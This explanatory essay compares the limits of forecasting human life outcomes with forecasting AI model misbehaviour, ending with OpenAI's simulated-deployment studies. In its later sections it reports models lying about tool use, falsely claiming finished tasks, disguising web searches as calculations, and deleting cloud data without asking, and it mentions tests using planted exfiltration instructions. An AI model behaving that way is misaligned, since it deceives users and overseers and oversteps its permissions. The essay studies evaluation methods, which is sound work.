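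The teams used very different techniques, but their predictions were much alike. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Averaging the submissions didn't improve accuracy much. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so when one team got a child's grades badly wrong, the other teams usually got them wrong too.

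The similarity between the teams' forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks that they had extracted everything the data contained. When an outcome is hard to predict, all sensible forecasts stay near the average and so resemble one another, whether or not any of them is close to the best possible. Suppose the best possible forecasts for some outcome have an R² of 0.2. Their mean squared distance from the truth is then 0.8 of the outcome's variance, but their mean squared distance from a guess of the average for every family is only 0.2 of it.

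The shared errors have a similar explanation. About 6% of the held-out families had an eviction. A model that gives every family a 6% chance has a squared error of 0.88 for each family with an eviction and less than 0.004 for each of the others. Any model whose predictions stay close to the average will therefore make its large errors on the same few families. Salganik and colleagues found that the hardest cases to predict were those far from the average, such as children with unusually high or low grades.

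### Forty families explain themselves

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families, concentrating on school grades. They chose families from the held-out group in three cities, and deliberately included the children whose grades were furthest above or below the winning model's prediction, along with some whose grades it had predicted well, for comparison. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

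They found three sources of irreducible error. One is events that happen after the last measurement, which was taken at age 9, so the model's data could not include them. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and mostly did well when he worked in the dining room under his parents' supervision. But during the term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

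Other facts existed early enough to be recorded, but the survey didn't cover them. One boy's landlord took an interest in the family and built a gym in the basement so the boy could pursue his passion for fitness. Such stories were common but all different, and the researchers found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have made the predictions much better.

The third source is coarse measurement. At age 9, a girl given the pseudonym Hennessey was asked how close she felt to her mother, and chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". She later told interviewers that she and her mother had physically fought, and that her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her survey answer did not distinguish her from children who were only a little distant from their mothers. The model predicted a grade point average of 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25.

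These explanations are plausible, but they come from people who already knew the outcomes. As Dawes and colleagues warned about parolees, finding a cause in someone's past is easier than predicting what it will lead to. Other boys surely played video games in the basement that term and got decent grades. The interviews are good evidence that all three kinds of gap exist, but they can't show how much of the error each accounts for.

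Charles's case also shows how much a prediction's accuracy depends on the outcome chosen. The model was wrong about the one term in which his grades were bad. His grades were good in the following years, so the prediction would have been closer to an average over several years, which better reflects what kind of student he was.

### Too many questions, too few families

Lundberg and colleagues argue that learning error was probably large too, in addition to the irreducible error. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible combinations, far more than the people who have ever lived. No two children will match on every variable, so a model has to predict similar grades for children who are similar in only some respects, and those can easily be the wrong respects.

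Expert knowledge can narrow the choice, but not by enough. Suppose an expert picks the 1,000 most promising variables and includes only their separate effects and the interactions between pairs. There are $1{,}000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ pairs, so the model has 500,500 effects to estimate. The teams had 2,121 families to learn from, and they knew the grades of only 1,165 of the children because of missing answers.

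The interviews suggest that a good forecast would need even more variables, for things like landlords and basements, but with so few families, adding them would probably increase the learning error. The winning model left 81% of the variance in grades unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that comes from each of the two kinds of error.

### Nearly 500 more outcomes

The organisers picked six outcomes from more than 1,600 variables measured at age 15, and those six might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*. They used data from the same study, collected up to age 9, to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. For each outcome, their software trained up to 15,160 models, selected the most promising one and scored it on families not used in the selection.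 On the outcomes from the Challenge, this procedure did about as well as the winning teams.

The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model was no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a regression with a single automatically chosen variable was 0.01. Grades and material hardship were therefore, if anything, among the easier outcomes to predict.

A few outcomes were much more predictable. The highest scores were 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent and 0.62 for the child's height, and household income reached 0.53. These outcomes change slowly or in a regular way. For height, a model that used only the child's sex and how tall the child was for their age at 9 matched the best of the thousands of complex models. This fits Lundberg and colleagues' guess that outcomes would be more predictable where an earlier value is a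 good guide to the later one, or where the time horizon is very short.

Broader outcomes were also somewhat easier to predict. Scales that combine several survey answers, such as a score for material hardship, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because combining answers partly cancels out the quirks of each one. But the difference is small, and many single answers were easier to predict than the typical scale.

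### Can anyone tell where the ceiling is?

Salganik and colleagues wrote that their results suggest "practical limits" to predictability in some settings, but stressed that they had studied only six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of people. Yan and Rahal think that even careful statements like this can mislead. They describe a life as an open system, meaning that it interacts with a changing world and no one can list everything that might affect it. They also note that new kinds of information keep becoming available. For example, researchers can now measure epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work) on a large scale, and language models can help them analyse essays that people wrote as children.

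Yan and Rahal argue that although a successful forecast proves an outcome was predictable, a failed one never proves it was unpredictable, because someone may succeed later with information the first forecaster lacked. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, where both work, summarises their conclusion by saying that in an open system, we can never know whether a forecast could be improved unless it is already perfect. Yan and Rahal also worry that if policymakers come to believe bad outcomes are unpredictable, they may give up on preventing them.

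The argument is sound, so 0.2 shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit on prediction. But the argument doesn't show how much richer data would improve forecasts, which can only be found out by testing. It would hold even if many years of work raised the score only to 0.21.

### Danish deaths

The best-known attempt is *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024), which used government registers covering all of Denmark's roughly six million inhabitants. The registers list jobs, incomes, addresses, hospital visits and diagnoses, dated to the day. The researchers turned each life into a sequence of events, much as a text is a sequence of words, and trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) on the sequences. One task of the model, called life2vec, was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within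 the next four years.

Savcisens and colleagues contrast their results with the Challenge, and write that with highly detailed data "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Yan and Rahal likewise cite the study as a sign that newer methods are beginning to allow high accuracy. But the two scores are not on the same scale. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a corrected version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, 11% higher than the baselines, which included life tables, logistic regression and simpler neural networks. This coefficient is the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and yes-or-no outcomes. (The correction allows for people who emigrated or went missing, and whose fate is unknown.)

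We can compare the correlation with R² by replacing each "yes" with the share of "yes" predictions that came true, and each "no" with the share of those people who died anyway. The R² of these new forecasts is the square of the correlation, or about 0.17, which is slightly below the Challenge's best scores for grades and hardship. The conversion is rough because it ignores any finer differences in risk that the model could detect, and because the correlation depends on how common deaths are in the test group. The outcome and the time horizon also differ. Still, the result is a poor basis for saying that richer data made lives predictable.

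Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) examined some of the model's worst errors in the study's preprint, *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. They looked up five people who had died although the model placed them in or near its lowest-risk group. Two had died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. The accidents, at least, are the same kind of later event that upset the predictions about the children.

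### Dutch births

Predicting the same outcome from different kinds of records would be a cleaner test of whether richer data helps. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) describe such a test in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. In a contest modelled on the Challenge, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained their models on register data for about four million people. Others used a survey that asked about health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have children, but it included only 987 people whose outcomes were known.

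The contest used the F1 score, which combines the percentage of new parents that a model identified and the percentage of the people it picked out who had a child. The best model for the registers identified 64% of the new parents, and 55% of the people it picked out had a child, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model identified 66% of the new parents, and 91% of the people it picked out had a child, for an F1 of 0.76. We can use these percentages and the share of people who had a child (15% in the registers and 22% in the survey) to calculate the squared correlation, the same measure we used for the Danish deaths.

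| Study | Outcome | Time horizon | Published score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Families Challenge | School grades | 6 years | R² 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Fragile Families Challenge | Material hardship | 6 years | R² 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Danish registers | Death | 4 years | Correlation 0.41 | about 0.17 |
| Dutch registers | Birth of a child | 3 years | F1 0.59 | about 0.27 |
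| Dutch survey | Birth of a child | 3 years | F1 0.76 | about 0.52 |

The survey result is much better than anything in the Challenge, mostly because of one question, which asked people whether they intended to have children. A model that used only the answers to that question had an F1 of 0.64, higher than most of the submitted survey models. The survey's F1 was higher than the registers' partly because a larger share of the survey sample had a child, which makes a high F1 easier to get. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model, which had four million life histories but no data on people's intentions, still had the larger squared error.

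More cases would hardly have helped, since the register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases. Newer methods didn't help either. A version of life2vec and a large language model, both adapted to the registers, each scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of a more conventional method combining many decision trees. Language models may be more useful where cases are scarce, because they have already learned much about education, work and illness from ordinary text. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model, fine-tuned on survey data about people's lives, whose predictions were competitive despite the small sample.

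Sivak and colleagues also used a simulation to estimate part of the irreducible error. Everyone in their simulated population has a fixed intention to have a child or not, and acts on it. Chance determines how soon a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth, and whose contraception fails. They then fitted a model using each simulated person's age, partnership status and intention, the only things besides chance that affected births in the simulation. Its F1 for the survey population was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception.

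By this estimate, biological chance alone keeps forecasts well short of perfect, but it does not explain why the best real model reached only 0.76. The rest of the gap could be due to missing information, learning error, or kinds of chance that the simulation left out, such as losing a job or meeting a new partner. The simulated ceiling also depends on what people know today. Yan and Rahal, two of the study's many co-authors, could fairly point out that some of what it treats as luck may depend on genes or exposure to pollutants. But to remove all of that luck, a forecaster would need to know what was happening in a couple's cells in a particular month, and Sivak and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever have such data.

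## Which limits on predicting people also apply to AI models?

A parole board can't release the same prisoner a thousand times under the same conditions and count how often he reoffends. A developer can do something close to this with a language model, because anyone who has the weights can copy them, give every copy the same input and record what each copy does. People also age and remember earlier tests. A model whose weights stay fixed doesn't age, and each run can start from an empty conversation with no trace of earlier runs, so a year's delay between test and use adds no error by itself.

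This makes it easy to build an actuarial table for one model, whose cases are its own runs. But to judge a new model by how earlier models with similar test results turned out, a developer needs a table whose cases are models, and there are few of those, whereas Burgess had 3,000 parolees. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that populations of AI systems are small and their members highly correlated. Suppose a developer has records of 30 models, and their conduct correlates at 0.5 because they share training data and methods. For estimating average behaviour, these records provide only as much information as $30/(1+29\times0.5)$, or about two, unrelated models. The resemblance helps to predict the next model if it comes from the same family, but not if its developers train it in a new way.

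Records also go out of date as developers change their models and users find new tasks for them. Often it isn't clear which system a test result applies to. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish the bare model from the same model with standing instructions, filters and tools around it, and compare the second to a fragile glass in a protective box. If an operator removes a filter, the old test results come from a system that is no longer in use.

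### Basements, landlords and web pages

Lundberg and colleagues suspected that their three sources of irreducible error would affect any prediction about the course of a life, at least to some degree. All three have counterparts in AI models.

One limit on prediction comes from events after the last observation. For a child, this might be a parent's death or a move to the basement. For a model with fixed weights, later events are mostly inputs: a user's message, a web page it opens, the state of the files it is editing, a message from another agent, or a note saved in its memory by an earlier session. Long tasks are harder to predict because the model's own random choices affect what it reads next. An agent that happens to open one file instead of another will have different text to work from at every later step. Further training is a more drastic event because it changes the weights, which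 can change the response to any input.

Testers can reduce this error by staging the situation they want to predict, which a parole board can't do with a parolee's chance meeting with his old friends. For example, a tester can write a web page with hidden instructions to send out a customer's data, have the model read it, and count how often the model obeys. The tester can then forecast roughly how likely the model is to obey if it reads a page like this. But even someone who understood the model perfectly couldn't work out from that alone how often it will come across such pages, because that depends on the world around it.

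For an AI model, the equivalent of an unmeasured feature, like the landlord who built a gym, is a condition that changes the model's behaviour but that no test varied. Two models could have identical records on 5,000 English prompts and behave quite differently in Korean, and no analysis of those records would tell them apart. Such a condition may look trivial. Some experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics question whether these experiments are valid. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests whether similar distractions affect language models, because many moral benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are built on the assumption that models have stable values. Signs that a test is under way could be another condition that changes behaviour but that no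 test varied.

Testers have a great advantage over sociologists because everything that happens to a fixed model between its release and its answer reaches it as input, and software can log all of it. Someone must first suspect that a condition matters, but they can then usually test it the same day, whereas the Fragile Families researchers had to wait years for the next round of interviews.

Coarse measurement is the limit that applies most directly to AI models. Like Hennessey's survey answer about her mother, the label "harmful" in a test record can cover very different things, such as a cruel joke and working instructions for a weapon. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that nearly half aim to measure something whose definition is contested or missing.

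Even when misbehaviour is clearly defined, the person or model grading the outputs makes mistakes. Suppose 3% of a model's outputs are bad, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag $0.03\times0.9+0.97\times0.02$, or 4.6%, of all outputs, and about four in ten of its flags will be wrong. With more runs, the tester's estimate will settle near 4.6% instead of the true rate of 3%.

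### One act, a rate, or ever

"Will this model misbehave?" can mean whether it will misbehave in its next answer, how often it will misbehave, or whether it ever will. People often confuse these questions, although the answer to one can be nearly certain while another concerns an outcome that is about as likely as not.

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of misbehaving each time it receives a certain kind of request, independently of other times, and the grading is perfect. A forecaster who knows the rate should give every answer a 3% chance of being bad. The irreducible error is the variance, $0.03\times0.97$, or 0.029, which looks small only because bad answers are uncommon. Always guessing the average gives the same error, so the forecaster's R² is zero.

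The rate is much easier to pin down. If a tester runs the model $n$ times and counts the bad answers, the standard error of the estimate, which is its typical distance from the true rate $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0291}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0017$$

for 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percentage points. The tester can be fairly confident that the rate under these conditions lies between about 2.7% and 3.3%. But after all that work, the next answer is no easier to predict than before.

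The chance that the model misbehaves at least once in $n$ requests is $1-0.97^n$. This chance rises quickly with $n$, so whether the model will misbehave at least once is at first harder to predict as $n$ grows, and then becomes almost certain.

| Outcome | Best forecast | Irreducible error |
|---|---|---|
| The next answer is bad | 3% | 0.029 |
| At least one of the next 23 is bad | 50% | 0.25 |
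| At least one of the next 100 is bad | 95% | 0.045 |
| At least one of the next 1,000 is bad | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| Share of the next 10,000 that are bad | 3% | 0.000003 |

If a model has millions of users, any behaviour common enough for testers to measure its rate will almost certainly occur after release, as long as users keep making the same kind of request. Acts so rare that no test has produced one are hard to predict, because the forecaster has no rate to put into the formula.

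The error of 0.17 percentage points is for predicting a rate, while the R² of 0.19 for children's grades is for predicting individual outcomes, so comparing them doesn't show that models are far more predictable than people. Insurers can also forecast next year's number of deaths in a large country quite closely without knowing who will die.

### What the same 3% can hide

The calculation above assumes 10,000 independent runs under the same conditions. In practice, a tester might write 100 prompts and run each one 100 times. That also produces 10,000 answers, but how much the tester learns from them depends on how the 3% of bad answers is spread across prompts. Every prompt might have a 3% chance of producing a bad answer, or three prompts in a hundred might always produce one while the other 97 never do.

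The law of total variance separates these possibilities. If $p_i$ is the rate for prompt $i$, then

$$p(1-p) = E\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The first term on the right is the variation that remains when the prompt is known, which comes from the random choice of tokens. The second is the variation between prompts. The second term divided by the total is a noise ceiling, the highest R² possible when predicting single answers from the prompt alone.

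| Where the 3% comes from | Sampling randomness | Variation between prompts | Highest possible R² | Standard error, 100 prompts × 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 3% rate | 0.029 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 points |
| One prompt in ten has a 30% rate, the rest 0% | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.28 | 0.91 points |
| Three in a hundred always fail, the rest never | 0 | 0.029 | 1 | 1.71 points |

In the last row, the 10,000 answers count as only 100 independent observations, because rerunning a prompt that always fails adds no information. The estimate of the overall rate is therefore ten times less precise than it would be with 10,000 independent answers. But someone who knows which prompts fail can predict perfectly whether any single answer will fail.

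Researchers who study people can't observe this separation directly, because each person lives through a given moment once. Sivak and colleagues had to simulate a population to estimate how much of the error in forecasting births is luck. With a model, the tester can rerun each prompt. The answers often vary considerably. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 26 models from four companies were repeatedly given the same decision problems in Korean, and some models were much more consistent than others. It also cites Wang and Wang, who found substantial inconsistency among 3.4 million answers to identical prompts about finance.

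### Honest in one room, cheating in the next

Rerunning prompts or adding similar ones reduces the noise in an estimate of a model's tendencies, but the estimate may not apply to other situations. Personality psychologists debated the same problem in people for decades.

Early researchers assumed that someone with an honest or outgoing character would show it nearly everywhere. *Character and Consistency*, a philosopher's chapter, reports that Hartshorne and May's very large 1928 study of honesty in schoolchildren found inconsistent behaviour even across quite similar situations. A year later, Theodore Newcomb reported on how outgoing 51 boys at a summer camp were in 21 situations. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls that Newcomb was shocked to find an average correlation between situations of only about 0.14.

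Walter Mischel had set off the main dispute with a 1968 book that reviewed such studies. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* reports that Mischel consistently found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4 between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another. With correlations that low, the most talkative person at a party is probably not the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists took this as an attack on the idea of personality.

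Seymour Epstein replied that single acts are too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait, and that researchers should average over many of them. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much this helps. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at $r$, then the average over $k$ situations correlates with the average over $k$ others from the same pool at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With Newcomb's 0.14 and 21 situations in each average, the result is 0.77. Fleeson reports that people's average behaviour in one week typically correlates at around 0.9 with their average in another, even though the typical person varies more from moment to moment than people differ from each other. He concludes that Mischel's side was right about momentary acts and Epstein's about averages.

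But what goes into the averages matters. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, gave 42 students watches that rang at random moments, twice a day for six weeks. Each time, the students noted how they felt and what they were doing. The estimated correlation between good mood at a single moment in company and at a single moment alone was only .10. Averages over about 20 moments of each kind correlated at .58, as Epstein would have expected.

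The results for cheerfulness were different. After a correction for measurement error, students' average cheerfulness in company during the first three weeks correlated at .70 with their average during the next three, and the correlation for cheerfulness when alone was also .70. But average cheerfulness in company correlated at only .17 with average cheerfulness alone. These numbers are rough because there were so few students, but the gap is large. Averaging cancels the variation from one party to the next, but not the difference between being at parties and being alone, which is present every time.

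Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare averages of behaviour to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it does not predict the weather on a given day. They looked instead for stable patterns of the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then Y". At a summer camp, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. One child, Child 9, was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when another child approached in a friendly way. A single average for aggression would not show this difference. The child's profile across five such situations was much the same in a second set of observations, with a correlation of .89.

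### When the mix of situations changes

A model's score on a test is an average over the mix of situations the testers chose. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary chats and 21% of long agent tasks. If chats make up 90% of the test and agent tasks the rest, the overall rate is $0.9\times1\%+0.1\times21\%=3\%$, and 10,000 independent runs will measure it to within a fraction of a percentage point. If customers then use the released model for agent tasks half the time, the rate rises to 11%, even though the model hasn't changed. A forecast based on the test would be off by eight percentage points, almost fifty times its standard error.

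A tester who had recorded separate rates for chats and agent tasks could have predicted the 11% once they knew the new mix. This is the practical argument for measuring "if… then" patterns in models. Voudouris and colleagues propose a similar approach, defining a tendency as the probability of an act given the properties of its context. They want testers to hold the system fixed, vary one property at a time (such as the strength of the incentive to lie) and plot how the probability changes. A model that testers can reset and rerun is ideal for this. But they admit that no mature theory explains which properties matter. And if customers start using the model for a kind of task that no tester included, reweighting the two old rates won't help.

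Models may be more consistent across situations than people are. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), most of the models tested kept their positions relative to the others, ranked by caution, across navigation, medical triage and finance. Newcomb had hoped to find this kind of consistency in his campers. A stable ranking is less useful to a developer with one model to release, because it would stay the same even if every model took twice as many risks in finance as in navigation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single belief, inferred from a highly capable model's behaviour, predicted its actions with an R² of 60% to 90%. Those predictions were for new cases, but they covered kinds of action that the researchers had already observed.

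A model may be unsafe even if it behaves very consistently in most situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a few serious deviations can change whether a model counts as safe overall, and that present evidence doesn't justify generalising about safety beyond a trivial range of situations. An agent that behaves well in 999 of 1,000 kinds of situation would have an excellent average even if it deleted its operator's backups in the other one.

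## How accurately do tests before release forecast misbehaviour after release?

A developer can rerun a model as often as it likes, but few of its tests reproduce the mix of situations that customers will create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives two examples of the resulting evaluation gap. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. But their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In the other example, models with strong benchmark scores gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

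These examples show that there is a gap, but not how large it is. To measure it, researchers have to record before release how often they expect a model to misbehave, then count how often it does afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for several of OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI, and no one outside the company has the conversations needed to check their results, but they published their failures in as much detail as their successes.

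### Replaying old conversations

For example, to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after its release in March 2026, the researchers drew user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They deleted everything after each message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet. Then another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for each of 20 known kinds, and the share of bad replies became the forecast. The researchers froze the forecasts and the grading instructions. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they graded a sample of its real replies in the same way and compared the rates.

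Eleven of the 20 categories are content that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 was the starting point, so there were 60 forecasts, one per category for each of the three later models. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They registered those for GPT-5.4 in advance and revised them about six weeks later, after improving the simulation but before looking at any outcomes.

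The method is more like an opinion poll than a parole hearing, because it predicts a rate over many replies, measured within a few weeks. Its evidence includes the new model's own replies to messages much like those it will soon receive. People who forecast human lives don't usually have evidence this close to the outcome, so this should be one of the easier kinds of forecast to get right.

### Better or worse than the last model?

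A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether a problem will grow or shrink. OpenAI usually tests this with difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. If the new model fails on more of them than the old one did, the developer can expect more failures in use. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, so they can be compared with the simulation in 27 cases across three releases.

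In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Across all 20 categories, including those with no difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right in nine and the difficult prompts in seven. Where the real rate changed by less than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, but small changes are partly noise, and getting their direction wrong does little harm.

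### How close were the rates?

Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This scale treats a rise from 1 to 10 the same as a rise from 10 to 100, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for the public, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would have been 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

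The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. If we use only the rates published for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88 on a log scale. GPT-5.2's old rates, used as a forecast without any testing, correlate with them at about 0.87. If we leave out the category the simulation forecast worst, the figures rise to 0.95 and 0.88, which suggests that the simulation improved on the old rates in most categories.

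The table shows some of the forecasts, in bad replies per 100,000. The last two columns give the factor by which each method missed.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Simulation's error | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
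| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

Williams and colleagues had registered a comparison between these two methods as their main test. For each category, they scored each method's forecast by the probability it gave to the number of bad replies they later counted. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three. The four-variable benchmark in the Fragile Families Challenge was similarly hard to beat.

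The result depended on a few common behaviours, which carry the most weight in the score. Leaving out fabricated facts alone would have put the simulation ahead. The researchers had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate in that category as 74 instead of 268, which made the assumption of no change look much less accurate than it was. Before they corrected the error, the p-value was 0.20. The test is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is useless, but it does not support the claim that the simulation is better overall.

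The simulation's forecasts were closer to the rates of misbehaviour seen after release than estimates from the difficult prompts were in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of these, and in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, but choosing categories this way favours the simulation, because it selects those where the assumption of no change was badly wrong. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change that much.

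Williams and colleagues predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Their forecast for lying about tools, which tripled, was almost exactly right. A developer who saw both forecasts before release could not have known which one was accurate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

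The automated audit did better with the same behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit detected it when the researchers later simulated that release, so running the audit beforehand would have alerted OpenAI to a problem that nobody had thought to test for. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in these releases, so this one success is weak evidence of how often the audit would miss something.

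### Is the remaining error irreducible?

The simulation can go wrong because it is an unrealistic copy of ChatGPT, or because people talk to the new model differently from how they talked to the old one. To separate these errors, the researchers later had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for its rate of misbehaviour when it continues conversations from GPT-5.2, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ for its rate when it continues its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its real rate. Then

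$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{different conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{unrealistic environment}}$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate, so a perfect forecast gives 1. The first factor on the right measures the effect of changing only the conversations, with the same model in the same simulation. The second measures the difference between the simulation and reality on the same conversations. If one factor is above 1 and the other below 1, the errors partly cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck.

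Most of the largest errors came from the environment. In a perfectly realistic one, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have missed by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. This part is learning error, since someone with the same conversations and the same model could have built a better copy and avoided it. (The match is loose, because irreducible and learning error split a squared error and this formula splits a ratio.)

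Any unavoidable error must come mainly from the change in conversations, because the old ones can't show exactly what people will write to the new model. But some of the remaining factor of 2.5 was avoidable. The researchers drew GPT-5.2's conversations from a period of several weeks, and they now think the most recent ones would have been a better guide. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

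Some of the apparent error is also counting noise. For example, GPT-5.2's rate for extremism is based on about two replies in a sample of roughly 200,000 conversations. Even a perfect method would have trouble matching a rate measured from so few cases. A larger sample would reduce this noise.

The factor of 2.5 is also specific to one release, in which people used ChatGPT much as before. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method is accurate when a new model can do something older ones could not, because there are no old conversations of that kind to replay.

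### Agents that change things

A realistic copy is much harder to build when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on the state of files and servers at that moment. The researchers also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. Instead, they have another language model simulate the tools' responses.

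The researchers tested how convincing the simulation was by showing a judge model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. After that, the judge picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. These tests used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees.

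OpenAI now uses the method in its release decisions. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later family of models, compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that faults common to both cancel out. It predicted that when coding, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when employees began to use the model, which is encouraging, but it did not publish the predicted and observed increases side by side.

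OpenAI also forecast GPT-5.5's rates before its release, but it later changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with the real rates infeasible.

### Did the model notice the difference?

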